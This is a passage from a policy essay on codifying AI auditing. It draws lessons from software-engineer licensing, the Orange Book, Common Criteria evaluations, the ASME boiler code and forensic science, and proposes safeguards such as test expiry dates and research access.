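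Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, give the detailed case against, from an ACM task force that they chaired. Some of it concerned a bad fit with the existing engineering licence, whose first exam covered subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Other objections apply almost unchanged to AI auditors:

- Examiners typically took three years to update an exam.
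- Candidates who lost marks on questions that needed judgement had brought legal challenges, so the examiners had switched to multiple choice. Knight and Leveson doubted that any multiple-choice test could measure skill with safety-critical software.
- There was no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software, and researchers had tested few of the field's techniques scientifically.
- Licensed engineers could face malpractice suits. Courts and insurers might then decide what counted as good practice, even where an engineer thought another method was safer.

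The second of these is a warning for anyone planning an exam in AI assurance. A practical exam with a clear result, like OffSec's, should survive a legal challenge better than one in which examiners grade a candidate's judgement.

#### An exam that hardly anyone took

A national exam in software engineering was introduced in 2013. Engineering societies and the Texas licensing board had developed it, as NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) recounts. NCEES, the body that runs US engineering exams, offered it five times to 81 candidates. Nineteen people registered for April 2018, and NCEES withdrew the exam after April 2019.

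Programmers had little reason to sit the exam, whatever its quality, so the numbers don't show that the ACM was right. Nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for companies, and Knight and Leveson had predicted that the exemption would cover almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often need one because states require a licensed engineer to approve designs for roads and buildings, but programmers faced no such requirement.

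The feared harms didn't get much of a test either, because a licence that few people hold can't do much to freeze methods or let courts decide them. No one knows whether compulsory licences would have prevented some of the serious software failures since 2000. The best-supported conclusion is that employers and workers will ignore a credential if the law doesn't require it and customers don't ask for it.

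Britain's planned register for AI assurance could easily end up like this. Its prospects are better in one respect, because assessors sell trust to outsiders, while programmers mostly work for employers who can see the results. California's register has the opposite problem, because auditors will have to join it and any bad rules attached to it will affect the whole market.

### Grading secure computers

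In the 1970s the US military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. Its researchers developed designs for such systems, and in 1983 the Defense Department turned their ideas into the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading commercial products.

The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for a mathematically verified design. At C2, users could decide who else could read their files. From B1 up, the computer also had to enforce labels such as "Secret", so that a program couldn't pass secret information to someone without clearance even if the user wanted it to. The evaluation centre at the National Security Agency expected companies to start at C2 and then move to higher grades.

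Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counts 76 completed security evaluations between 1984 and 1998, of which only 15 were at B2 or above, including repeat evaluations of the same products. There was little demand for the higher grades, and commercial customers had no use for the labels. An experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system based on the underlying security model was almost unusable for military messages. Designers could make such systems practical by adding exceptions, but these weakened the security guarantee.

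Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the Orange Book's criteria distilled what many researchers considered the soundest proven principles. But the book was explicitly about standalone computers, and offices were about to connect theirs. Expert agreement therefore didn't prevent the field from codifying the wrong thing. Lipner judges that the book diverted significant research effort into "blind alleys" and seems to have done more harm than good.

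Lipner reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later created Microsoft's process for developing secure software, so he is partly judging a scheme he took part in. He credits the scheme with making companies pay attention to security, and says it is an open question whether they would have added the C2 features anyway.

#### What the text left out

An early draft named example systems for each grade, but the final version didn't. The authors had worked on these problems together for years and knew what they meant by terms such as "named objects". Many of the evaluators who had to apply the text hadn't been part of that group. The authors had left out things they didn't realize they needed to say, as the physicists did when they wrote about their lasers.

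IBM's security product RACF was one of the draft's examples for C2, but in 1984 it received only a C1 rating, apparently because it couldn't ensure that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. Evaluators and companies argued about such points for 15 years in an online forum with more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

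Evaluators also began to demand design documents for the lower grades, though the Orange Book barely required them at that level. Companies hired people to write the documents for the evaluators, and their own engineers didn't use them, a clear case of what Power calls decoupling.

#### Certificates for old versions

The Common Criteria, the international scheme mentioned earlier, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. The complaint that evaluations were slow and covered outdated products is best documented for this later scheme. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, surveyed 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products. Ten said that products on the approved list weren't the current versions, and seven said that products they needed weren't on it. Companies took about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could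 begin.

The effect of delay is easy to calculate. If an evaluation starts on a version's release date and takes *E* months, and a new version comes out every *T* months, the certified version is the current one for a share of the time equal to

1 − *E*/*T*

When an evaluation takes 12 months and the product changes every 18 months, the certificate is current one-third of the time. If the product changes every 12 months or more often, the certificate is never current. Companies could ask evaluators to check only what had changed, which helps if most of the product stays the same. But a newly trained AI model may differ from the last one in ways that nobody can list.

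The scheme also had benefits. Fifteen of the 18 agencies reported some, and officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product, leading to two or three fixes on average. But the scheme had never collected data on these flaws, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with the companies. Its managers therefore had no figures to answer critics who called it a waste of money, as one did in GCN (2007).

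Companies could also withdraw a security feature from the evaluation after someone found a flaw in it, and still get a certificate for the rest of the product. The certificate meant only that a product met the claims its maker had chosen to submit. By the late 1990s, Lipner writes, independent vulnerability hunters had shown that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". In 2014 the people running the American scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited the scheme to narrow tests of specific features.

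This is the closest analogy to frontier AI auditing, since it also involved a fast-moving technology, a few powerful companies, secret information and a government worried about national security. Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance levels resembles the Orange Book's grades, since both define top grades that hardly anyone could reach at the time. An important difference is that the Orange Book specified how to build a secure product, while the assurance levels grade the evidence behind an auditor's conclusion. The Orange Book's history suggests an easy way to improve the scale: publish several worked audits at each level, so that auditors who didn't help write the definitions can see what they mean.

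### Boilers and a margin for ignorance

Boiler rules are the standard example of a technical code that saved lives. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts responded with rules for boilers, and other states began to write their own. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 to draft a uniform code, and the first edition is dated 1914. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though boilers ran at higher pressures.

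The boiler code wasn't the only reason explosions declined. Steel improved, insurers were already inspecting boilers, and factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors. The code also wasn't early by most measures, so it is better evidence for codifying in general than for codifying early. Engineers had already been building boilers for more than a century, and in the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had run federally funded experiments on why they exploded.

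The part most relevant to AI is how its authors dealt with what they didn't know. An engineer can estimate the pressure at which a cylindrical boiler will burst:

burst pressure = (strength of steel × thickness × strength of seam) / radius

A boiler made of steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with a shell half an inch thick, a radius of 30 inches and a seam 80% as strong as the plate, has a calculated bursting pressure of about 733 pounds per square inch. The code divided this by a safety factor of five, which limited the boiler to about 147. That margin covered poor steel, corrosion and forms of cracking that metallurgists didn't yet understand. ASME reduced the factor in later editions as materials and inspections improved.

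AI evaluators have no such formula. Dividing a model's score on a hacking test by five doesn't produce a safe score, because nobody knows how the score relates to real damage. Evaluators also don't yet have the evidence to set a safety margin for elicitation.

Boiler engineers also learned from their mistakes quickly, because everyone in town knew when a boiler had exploded. Some AI failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are similarly obvious, and a code for containing AI agents could improve after each one.

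### Forensic methods that became routine before anyone tested them

In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that researchers had not rigorously shown that any forensic method except DNA analysis could consistently link evidence to a specific person with a high degree of certainty. By then, American courts had been convicting people on evidence from these other methods for generations.

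Many of these methods were developed in police laboratories to solve crimes, while DNA analysis came from academic biology. Examiners learned from senior colleagues, wrote manuals and set up certification. An Illinois court accepted fingerprint evidence in 1911, and later judges could cite earlier decisions instead of asking for error rates. The field looked like a mature profession from the outside because it had nearly everything on Wilensky's list, but it lacked the research.

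Fingerprint examiners also had a written procedure, in which they analysed a print, compared it, evaluated the match and had a colleague verify it. The committee thought it too general to ensure that two examiners would reach the same result. Verification also failed in 2004, when FBI examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Their colleagues and an independent expert appointed by a court confirmed the match. Spanish police then matched the print to another man.

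In 2011, researchers from the FBI and the nonprofit company Noblis finally ran a large test. They gave 169 examiners pairs of prints whose true sources the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of those where the prints came from the same person. The method was useful but fallible, and examiners could have known its approximate error rates decades earlier if somebody had funded the study.

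An evaluator who clears a model after an alignment test may never learn that the conclusion was wrong, just as a forensic examiner may never learn that an innocent person went to prison. Experience then makes them more confident but not more accurate. The comparison is weaker for hacking tests, which have clearer results. Evaluators can also use auditing games to measure how often an alignment test misses a problem.

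### How early codes do harm

The cases suggest five ways in which codification can do harm, with evidence of very different quality.

| Mechanism | How it works | Clearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | People keep using a method because others already rely on it | Strong: courts kept admitting forensic methods without known error rates |
| Work aimed at the metric | People do what the assessor will check, and little else | Strong: computer companies wrote design documents that only evaluators used |
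| False assurance | Buyers or the public read more into a result than it supports | Strong for forensic evidence; plausible for "bias audits" |
| Exclusion of outsiders | Rules keep out people who could do the work or find its faults | Moderate: the Orange Book scheme admitted only American companies, so other countries built rival schemes |
| Less discovery | Money and talent go to the official method and not to better ones | Weaker: mainly Lipner's judgement that research went into blind alleys |

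Opponents of early codification tend to fear the last of these most, and it is the hardest to prove. Nobody can observe the research that computer scientists would have done without the Orange Book. ASME kept revising the boiler code as engineers learned more, which suggests that a standard need not stop discovery.

Timing explains less about these failures than one might expect. New York used a measure that was decades old, and forensic examiners had a century to do their research. In all of these failures, nobody had to find out whether the required method was working. GAO made almost the same complaint about the Common Criteria programme.

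### Safeguards for a code that may be wrong

#### Expiry dates

An audit under Local Law 144 expires after a year, but the formula it uses has no end date. An AI code should set an end date for the required test as well as for the certificate. For example, a test of hacking ability might lose its official status after 12 months unless a review showed that it could still distinguish strong models from weak ones. Developers could drag out the review to let a tough test lapse, so they should have to keep reporting results on the old test until a replacement is ready, though those results should not count as a pass.

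#### A duty to revise

An expiry date achieves little if nobody has the money or data to review the code. The code should name the body responsible for the review, pay for its work and require auditors to send it summaries of what they found, which tests found it and what the developer fixed. GAO recommended that the Common Criteria programme consider collecting such information, and noted that summaries could respect confidentiality agreements.

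If a required test finds nothing in 40 audits, the models may be safe or the test may be useless. The reviewing body could find out by slipping a few models with known faults into the audits. The body also needs some protection from politics. The National Academies committee wanted an independent federal institute for forensic science, but Congress never created one. The Justice Department set up a commission instead in 2013, and it closed four years later.

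#### Limits where the reader will see them

American officials warned that being on the Common Criteria list didn't make a product secure, but such warnings do little good in a policy document that buyers never open. New York could replace "bias audit" on employers' websites with something like "comparison of selection rates by sex and race; age, disability and accuracy not tested". The summary of an AI audit should state, in the same sentence as its conclusion, which dangers the auditor didn't test for. It should also list anything the developer withdrew after the audit began, so that a company can't quietly drop a control that failed.

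#### Protected access for research

The FBI and Noblis researchers could measure examiners' errors because they had examiners, prints and known answers. To check AI audits, outside researchers would need similar material, such as older models, past test logs and the auditors' conclusions. Developers have legitimate secrets, but many of these lose value within a year or two, so delaying the release of this material would often be enough to protect them.

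Legal protection has to cover people who depart from the code. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who follow established best practices, but outsiders exposed the weaknesses of Common Criteria evaluations by attacking products in ways the evaluators hadn't. It would be better to protect researchers who act in good faith, avoid harming users and report what they find. The code could also reserve a fixed share of each audit for tests it doesn't prescribe. A fifth of the working time in a three-week audit would be three days. If auditors kept using that time to find problems that the required tests missed, the reviewing body would know which part of the code to replace first.
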